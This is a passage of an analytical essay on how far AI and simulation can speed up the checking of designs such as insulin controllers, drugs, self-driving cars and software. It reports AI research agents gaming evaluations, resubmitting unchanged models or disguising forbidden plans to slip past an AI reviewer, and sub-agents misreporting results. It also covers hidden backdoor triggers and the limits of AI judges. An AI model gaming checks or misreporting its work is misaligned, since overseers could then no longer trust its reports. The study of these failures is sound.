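Withheld measurements cover only the conditions under which they were taken. Old glucose records, for example, show what happened under old controllers. The measurements also become less useful once developers use them to pick the best controller, because the top score overstates that controller's quality even when the scores come from real patients. If developers test twenty equally good controllers, each on a different group of 40 patients, and patients' results have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best score will be about three points too high on average. Developers then need fresh measurements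 to estimate that controller's true performance.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had to deal with these problems in an experiment where AI did most of the research and much of the checking. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery, out of small language models. For each kind, the agents tried to raise the models' scores on three to five public tests. The combined score was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, instead of the 53% an ordinary average would give.

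The more independent evidence came from tests that the agents weren't trying to improve. Each kind of misbehavior had one additional test that the agents never saw, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten kinds. Chen and colleagues also used the hidden tests to choose which methods to study further, so they treated a tool called Petri as the final test. In Petri, one AI model stages conversations designed to provoke misbehavior and another scores the replies. The chosen methods improved almost all Petri scores.

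This is not fully circular, because people chose the public tests and some have fixed answers. But AI models also judged parts of the results, and Opus 4.8 checked its own work. One copy approved the agents' code before each run, and another confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheaters resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, while some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The true number could be higher, since Opus 4.8 might overlook tricks that another copy finds reasonable. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

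In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The experiment used Petri both to guide the search and to measure its success, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiment. None of the tests could reveal a kind of misbehavior that nobody had thought to test for.

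Planted faults are another source of known answers. In 2010 a small group secretly added a fake signal to data from the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors, and the other scientists found it and prepared to announce it before learning it was fake. Developers can test an AI evaluator the same way, by mixing controllers with known flaws into its normal work so that it can't easily recognize the test.

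Planted flaws also give a rough estimate of how many natural ones remain. If an evaluator finds 18 of 20 planted flaws and nine natural ones, it seems to catch 90% of flaws, which suggests there were ten natural flaws and it missed one. But if natural flaws are only half as easy to find as planted ones, there were 20 and it missed eleven. Weber made the same objection to artificial pulses, and here too developers need some physical tests to measure the difference.

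### What experts can judge

People can judge things that no test or proof covers, such as whether a research question was worth asking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of the main questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who had written those papers then graded what the agents wrote.

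The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on good ideas too early. One agent tried a few methods without success and concluded that no method of that kind could work. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had similar problems.

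The agents' own AI review tool never recommended accepting a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it noticed many of the faults that the experts later criticized. But it mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the experts' verdicts. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that opinion too much weight.

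These results don't establish whether the AI reviewers can recognize good research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Giving the AI reviewers the original authors' papers as well would be a simple way to find out more. An AI evaluator for insulin controllers likewise needs to be tested on both good and bad controllers.

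In this experiment, AI checked AI successfully in one respect. Agents doing parts of the work made up or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught all five cases. It had been told to double-check their work and could compare their claims with the experiments' actual output.

Expert judgment is also an imperfect standard. The researchers, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of them disclose that they already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Ordinary peer review is inconsistent too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

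The authors' opinions were valuable because they had spent months on the same questions. An expert who reads only an AI's summary of its own work contributes much less, because the AI has already chosen what the expert sees. Careful reading is also slow. OpenAI says its model has proved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, in 1,147 pages. The company is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

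### Outcomes in real use

The most relevant evidence about a product is usually what happens after people adopt it. Ding and Wang (2026), who work for Alibaba, propose in *Grounded Scaling* using such outcomes to train and check AI agents. Their main example is an agent that buys supplies for a business. Records that don't depend on the agent's own account of the purchase show whether the payment cleared, the shipment arrived and the goods met the specification.

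Ding and Wang measure a trading platform by δ, the probability that its response to one step is correct according to an independent record. They distinguish δ from consistency: a platform that gives the same wrong price every time is perfectly consistent but has a δ of zero. The same is true of a simulator that returns the same wrong answer on every run. If each step is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, a six-step purchase succeeds about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

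This is a good anchor for purchases, and Ding and Wang limit their claim to tasks with outcomes that someone can verify economically, physically or through several parties. It works less well when the easily recorded outcome isn't the important one. A pump maker can see that a patient keeps ordering supplies, which shows that she is still wearing the pump but not that it is protecting her eyes and kidneys. Damage to them may take many years to appear. Evidence from use also comes too late for the first people harmed, so it can correct a tester but can't be the only protection.

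### What judges' disagreements can prove

Developers can sometimes tell that an AI judge is inaccurate even when they have no anchor. If two judges disagree about whether a controller is safe, one of them is wrong. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 100 controllers. They must have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one judge was wrong 15 times or more. If the developers require 90% accuracy, they know that at least one judge has failed, even without knowing which controllers are safe.

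Corrada-Emmanuel turns this idea into a general alarm. His method works out how accurate the judges could be for every possible number of answers of each kind in the answer key. The alarm goes off if none of these possibilities lets all the judges meet the required accuracy. When the calculation is right, the method never gives a false alarm, even if the judges' errors are correlated. But it can't identify which judge is at fault.

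His own example seems to contain a mistake. Two graders, GPT-4 and a group of people, compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose answer A, answer B or a tie:

| | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's choices | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The group's choices | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible answer key | 7 | 13 | 5 |
| GPT-4 right, under this key | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The group right, under this key | 4 | 13 | 3 |

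Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would let both graders be right more than half the time on every kind of answer. But the key in the table would, and it also matches the paper's count of how often each pair of choices occurred, so the alarm should not have gone off. Someone should check the calculation before relying on the alarm, though this discrepancy doesn't affect the logic of the method.

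The method's main weakness is that it can't detect mistakes that the judges share. If two judges both approve the same 30 dangerous controllers, they agree on every one and the alarm doesn't go off. The method can therefore prove that the judges are worse than required, but not that they are good enough. Because AI models often share errors, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the judges meet the requirement.

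Disagreements between judges can still guide physical testing. If two judges disagree on 100 of 1,000 controllers, testing some of those 100 will show which judge is better. The developers should also test a random sample of the 900 on which the judges agree, because any errors the judges share will be among them. If they test 60 and find that the judges were right about all of them, the judges are probably wrong about no more than 5% of the 900.

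### When checking is easier than generating

Optimists about AI checking AI often argue that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. If the same holds for research and engineering, a person or a weaker but trusted model could check a stronger model's work.

Machine-checked proofs are the best example. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so people need to understand only that code to trust the result. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to write and check the formal version, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Without a formal version, checking can still depend on human experts. OpenAI says in *Our First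 Proof submissions* (2026) that its model's proofs for ten research-level problems are hard to verify without expert review.

Some kinds of claim are easier to check than others. One recorded night of low glucose proves that a controller can fail, and anyone can check the recording. Unless someone can prove that a controller never fails, no similarly short piece of evidence can establish it. An AI may write a controller in a minute, but searching for the one combination of meals, exercise and sensor faults that makes it dangerous could take years. Checking is also slow when the outcome takes a long time to appear, as with a treatment meant to prevent kidney disease.

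Deliberate concealment can make checking much harder than generating. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that someone can hide a trigger in an AI model that is extremely hard to find without knowing what it is. A tester might run the model for years without setting off a trigger that could have been added in an afternoon.

Developers can sometimes make checking easier by requiring the AI to submit a proof with its design. For example, each new insulin controller could come with a proof that it never gives more than 4 units in any 60-minute period. The AI might find the proof hard to produce, but a small program could check it in seconds, and a person could read the one-line rule to confirm that it covers every 60-minute period, not just those that start on the hour. The proof wouldn't show whether 4 units is safe for a particular patient after she goes running, so someone would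 still have to measure her glucose.

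## How much faster the whole cycle becomes

Because some physical measurements will remain, how much time virtual testing saves overall depends mostly on how much of the checking it can replace. If v is the share of checking time that developers can make virtual, and s is how many times faster that share then runs, the whole process speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − v) + v/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program gets when only part of it is sped up. Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip follows the same formula, with v = 2/3 and s = 10.

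| Share made virtual, v | Speed-up if s = 10 | Speed-up if s = 1,000 | Speed-up if s is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once a simulator is fast, making it faster adds little to the overall speed-up. At v = 0.9, going from a thousand times faster to a million times faster raises the overall speed-up from 9.9 to 10. Moving half of the remaining physical work into the thousand-times-faster simulator would raise it to 19.6.

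The share v is measured by time rather than by number of tests. Suppose a controller must pass 100 tests, of which 99 take an hour each and one takes six months. If developers make all 99 short tests virtual, they can truthfully report that 99% of their tests are virtual, but the process is only about 2% faster.

The FDA's virtual breast-imaging trial was about a hundred times faster than the human one if we count only the main computing run. The whole project was about 2.3 times faster, because building the simulator also takes time.

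### Tests that wait for each other

A company with enough volunteers can test 500 controllers in the six months it takes to test one. But if each controller is designed to fix faults found in the previous one, five rounds of testing take two and a half years, however many volunteers there are. The total time therefore depends more on the longest chain of successive tests than on the number of tests.

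A simulator can shorten the chain by letting developers work through several versions between physical trials. How much this helps depends on whether the version they finally choose passes. If each physical trial has a probability q of success, and every failure sends the developers back for another try, they need 1/q trials on average:

| Chance of passing each trial | Average number of trials | Average time |
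|---|---|---|
| 20%, without simulation | 5 | 2.5 years |
| 50%, with a fair simulator | 2 | 1 year |
| 90%, with a very good simulator | 1.1 | 6.7 months |

Even a perfect simulator can't bring the time below six months unless doctors accept its results in place of the last trial.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists would ask whether real and virtual tests are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes up for less of the other, or complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. They often describe the relationship with this formula:

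Y = ((1 − a)R^ρ + aV^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here R and V are the amounts of real and virtual testing, Y is the rate at which developers finish checking designs, and a is the weight on virtual testing. R, V and Y all start at 1. If ρ = 1, the two kinds of test are perfect substitutes, and enough virtual testing can produce any rate of progress. If ρ < 0, they are complements, and Y has a ceiling however large V becomes. Amdahl's law is the special case in which ρ = −1, a = v and V = s, so it assumes that neither kind of test can replace the other.

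*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post about AI research, uses the same formula with researchers' thinking in place of virtual tests and computing power in place of real ones. With equal weights, the ceilings are:

| ρ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | none |

The post puts economists' estimates between −1.2 and −0.15, mostly for labor and equipment in ordinary industries, and argues that the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that the estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to equipment changed by only about a factor of two, so they are a poor guide to thousandfold changes. Another is that bottlenecks tend to weaken as organizations rearrange their work. A factory with twice as many workers and the same machines is crowded at first, but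 its managers later find ways to use the extra people.

A commenter adds that the ceiling depends heavily on the starting point. If the field had only one slow researcher, the formula would predict that billions of superintelligent researchers could work only a few times faster than that one person, which is absurd.

These objections also apply to testing. Hospitals and regulators designed today's trials when little simulation was available, and they might find ways to use it better. But another of the post's arguments doesn't carry over to medicine. A company can run twice as many experiments on the same computers when its AI programs become twice as efficient, but a better insulin controller doesn't shorten a six-month trial.

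### Why accuracy can outweigh volume

Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation, even though laboratory tools improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year after the 1980s and 1990s, and that testing a library of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper. Scannell and Bosley suspect that the tests became worse at predicting what would work in people, and that this outweighed the gains in speed.

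Scannell and Bosley's model gives every candidate drug a test score and a true result. Both follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them, r, is the test's predictive validity. Candidates that score above a cutoff go on to the next stage, so a company that tests more candidates can raise the cutoff and still advance as many. Over much of the range they examined, raising r by 0.1 increased the share of good drugs among those selected more than testing ten times as many candidates did. In some cases, a 0.1 change in r can offset a hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

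The earlier example of choosing the top-scoring design gives a similar result. The winner's average true quality in that example is proportional to r:

| Designs tested | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 2.70 |
| 100,000 | 2.19 | 2.63 | 3.07 |

With 1,000 designs, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the chosen design about as much as testing ten times as many. A surrogate model that ran 100 times faster but lowered r from 0.7 to 0.5 would leave the developers with a slightly worse design.

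Using several mediocre tests doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a tenth of candidates are good, and each test passes the top tenth. In the model, a company using one test with r = 0.9 has to screen 14 candidates for every good one it finds. It has to screen 33 with two tests at 0.7 and 70 with three at 0.6, if the tests correlate with each other as closely as with the true result. A second test can even lower the share of good candidates among those that pass if it mostly repeats the first and predicts the outcome poorly.

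Scannell and Bosley's mathematics is sound, but their explanation of rising drug costs is a hypothesis. They suggest that good laboratory models of a disease lead to good treatments, after which researchers move on to diseases with worse models. Testing this would require knowing the predictive validity of many old models, which companies have rarely measured. Accuracy also helps most when good candidates are rare, as in an early search through thousands of compounds, so it would help less in choosing among a few controllers that all work fairly well.

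### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the clearest numbers because companies can count miles and crashes. In the United States, crashes kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death for the company to be 95% confident that their death rate is no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from a study by the research organization RAND. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

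More demanding questions take longer to answer. Kalra and Paddock's RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, concludes that they sometimes require hundreds of billions of miles, and that test driving alone can't establish safety before the cars go on sale. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates of 5 to 30 billion miles from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, but argues that the statistical methods behind them are inaccurate when there are few crashes.

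Unlike the months of a six-month trial, test miles can accumulate in parallel. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with 100 cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. But testing at that scale amounts to releasing the product, and if those cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die along the way.

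Simulation can skip most of the uneventful driving. Researchers at the University of Michigan surrounded a real car on a test track with virtual vehicles, driven by an AI that had learned to create danger. Michigan Engineering (2023) reports that this makes testing thousands of times faster. According to Mcity, the university's test facility, the researchers removed the long uneventful stretches from traffic data and trained the virtual vehicles only on the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light.

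To turn the results into a crash rate, developers have to correct for the extra danger. Suppose a driver runs a red light in front of the car once every 10,000 miles on real roads but once every ten miles in the test. Each test crash caused this way then counts as a thousandth of a crash. At that rate, 275,000 test miles could stand in for 275 million, and 100 cars could drive them in under five days.

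The accuracy of the answer depends on the estimate of once every 10,000 miles, which has to come from real traffic. *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), from CCAT, the federally funded research center behind the work, explains that Mcity's simulations use data from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. Those sensors can record a rare event only if it happens there. The method therefore saves time in testing known dangers but does much less to reveal unknown ones.

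In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. This sequence would have been hard to anticipate, but once engineers knew about it, they could simulate it as often as they liked.

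Simulated testing can also miss failures in ordinary situations. Waymo, which tests heavily in simulation, recalled its software in December 2025 after its robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses. Engineers could have foreseen this situation, so a better list of test situations, or a stricter standard for approving the software, might have prevented the failure without more real-world driving.

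*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) contrasts testing chosen situations with relying only on total mileage. Such testing also helps with software updates. Strictly, 275 million miles are evidence only about the software version that drove them. A company that updated its software every month would need about 15,000 cars driving around the clock to repeat the test each time. But it can rerun a set of simulated situations overnight, then rely on the older road miles to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

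### Drug development

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Even so, it expects smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, and drug development is one of its two examples. Virtual tests affect the stages of drug development very differently:

| Stage | Illustrative length | What virtual testing can shorten | What it leaves |
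|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound | 2 years | Screening, and the number of compounds that chemists make | Making and measuring the most promising ones |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1.5 years | Checks for well-understood harms, such as irregular heartbeat | Harms with unknown causes |
| Human trials | 6 years | Choosing doses, and recruiting patients if the trial can be smaller | Following each patient for the full period |
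| Regulatory review | 1 year | Little, and simulations may give reviewers more to read | Deciding whether the evidence is good enough |

If the first two stages took no time, the total would fall from ten and a half years to seven, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Suppose recruitment takes two of the six years of human trials and simulation halves it. The speed-up then rises to 1.75 times. For a tenfold speed-up, the whole process would have to take about as long as the regulatory review does now, which would leave no time for human trials.

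A more accurate simulator could also reduce the number of human trials needed. If better predictions doubled the share of drugs that succeed in people, from the roughly 10% that the FDA's figure implies to 20%, companies would need half as many trials for each drug they brought to market. Companies run many trials at once, so this would mostly save money rather than years, but it would also spare patients from taking drugs that don't work.

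The simulator would have to predict results in people to achieve this. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomized human trials. If a simulator's predictions correlate at 0.9 with animal results, and animal results correlate at 0.5 with human results, the simulator's correlation with human results is only about 0.45, unless it also contains information about people that the animal tests lack. It would be faster than the animal tests but slightly worse at predicting human results.

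Rare side effects usually appear only after approval. By the rule of three, doctors have to treat about 30,000 people to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one in 10,000. Most drug trials include far fewer people. A simulator could predict the side effect earlier only if its builders already understood the cause.

### Software

Programmers already test their work at machine speed, so software gives an idea of what happens when v is close to 1. The best example may be the conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to another programming language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of an AI model translated roughly half a million lines of code in 11 days in May. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so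 he has an interest in the result.

Two other copies of the model reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. But the main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million comparisons between what the program does and what it should do. The tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so they worked on the new version too. Sumner merged the new code once it passed every test on six kinds of computer system.

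The new version still had 19 known faults that the old one didn't. One of them lowered the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests never reached that limit, but some users' projects did.

Sumner was confident enough to merge the code on May 14, but not to release it. Anthropic's own Claude Code began using it on June 17. Willison (2026), a programmer who examined his copy of Claude Code, found on July 19 that Bun's latest standard release was still the old version and the new one was available only as a preview. The AI made the writing alone 33 times faster. If a hand-written version would have needed the same period of caution after merging, the AI made the whole project about 9 times faster when measured up to its use in Claude Code, and less than 6 times faster when measured up to July 19.

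Bun was also unusually easy to check, because the old program defined what the new one should do. An insulin controller translated into another programming language would be similar, since developers could compare its doses with the original's. A controller that works in a new way would be harder to check, because nobody has a list of correct doses.

At most companies, people also have to review changes. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed. The company reached the target after ten months, with these effects on review:

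| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Total changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up by letting AI do more of the reviewing and by having people approve more changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is encouraging, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is weak evidence of whether the code will be easy to maintain. They also attribute only part of the doubling to AI, and their main estimate of its effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

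Open-source projects show some of the same strain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that maintainers closed most AI-assisted changes without an explicit review. Reviewing AI-written code can also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They compared more than 100,000 developers with similar developers a year earlier who hadn't adopted AI tools. With the newest tools added to the older ones, the developers' output rose by these multiples:

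| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Recorded changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

By Amdahl's law, a 17-fold gain in writing code would make releases 1.3 times as frequent if writing took about a quarter of the time needed for a release. The comparison is rough because AI may simply write longer code.

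Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it (ρ = −3), which makes the two strong complements. With equal weights on both, a single stage could speed up by a factor of at most about 1.26. Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the results, although the researchers matched developers on past activity and checked whether the groups' trends already differed before adoption.

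Besides testing and review, the human work between code and release includes deciding what to build. Demand may be another limit. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users just hadn't found them yet. Faster testing wouldn't help much in either case.

### What keeps its own pace

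Long-term effects are slow to measure, but people may have to measure them only once. A trial that ended in 1993 followed 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes for an average of six and a half years, and found that tighter glucose control reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Because of that trial, developers can use a few months of glucose readings as evidence about harm that takes years to appear. They can use a simulator's glucose predictions in the same way.

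Such shortcuts sometimes fail. In the 1980s, doctors gave people recovering from heart attacks drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with those heartbeats were more likely to die. A randomized trial then found that patients taking two of the drugs died more often than those taking a placebo. A simulator that correctly predicted the drugs' effect on those heartbeats would have made them look beneficial.

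People also respond to new products in ways that old data don't include. A patient who trusts her insulin pump may stop estimating her meals carefully, and drivers may learn to cut in front of robotaxis that always brake. Researchers can observe these habits only after people have had time to form them. Regulators, doctors and reviewers also need time to think. Forethought compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to people being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

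Finally, developers have to recalibrate a simulator as designs change. Suppose 99% of checking is virtual and runs a thousand times faster, making checking 91 times faster overall. If every tenth design is unusual enough to need new physical measurements, and these take half as long as the old check, checking is only about 16 times faster on average. If every second design needs them, it is less than 4 times faster. A generator that mostly makes small improvements to known controllers could get most of the benefit of a fast simulator, while one that keeps proposing new kinds of controller would spend much of its time waiting for measurements.
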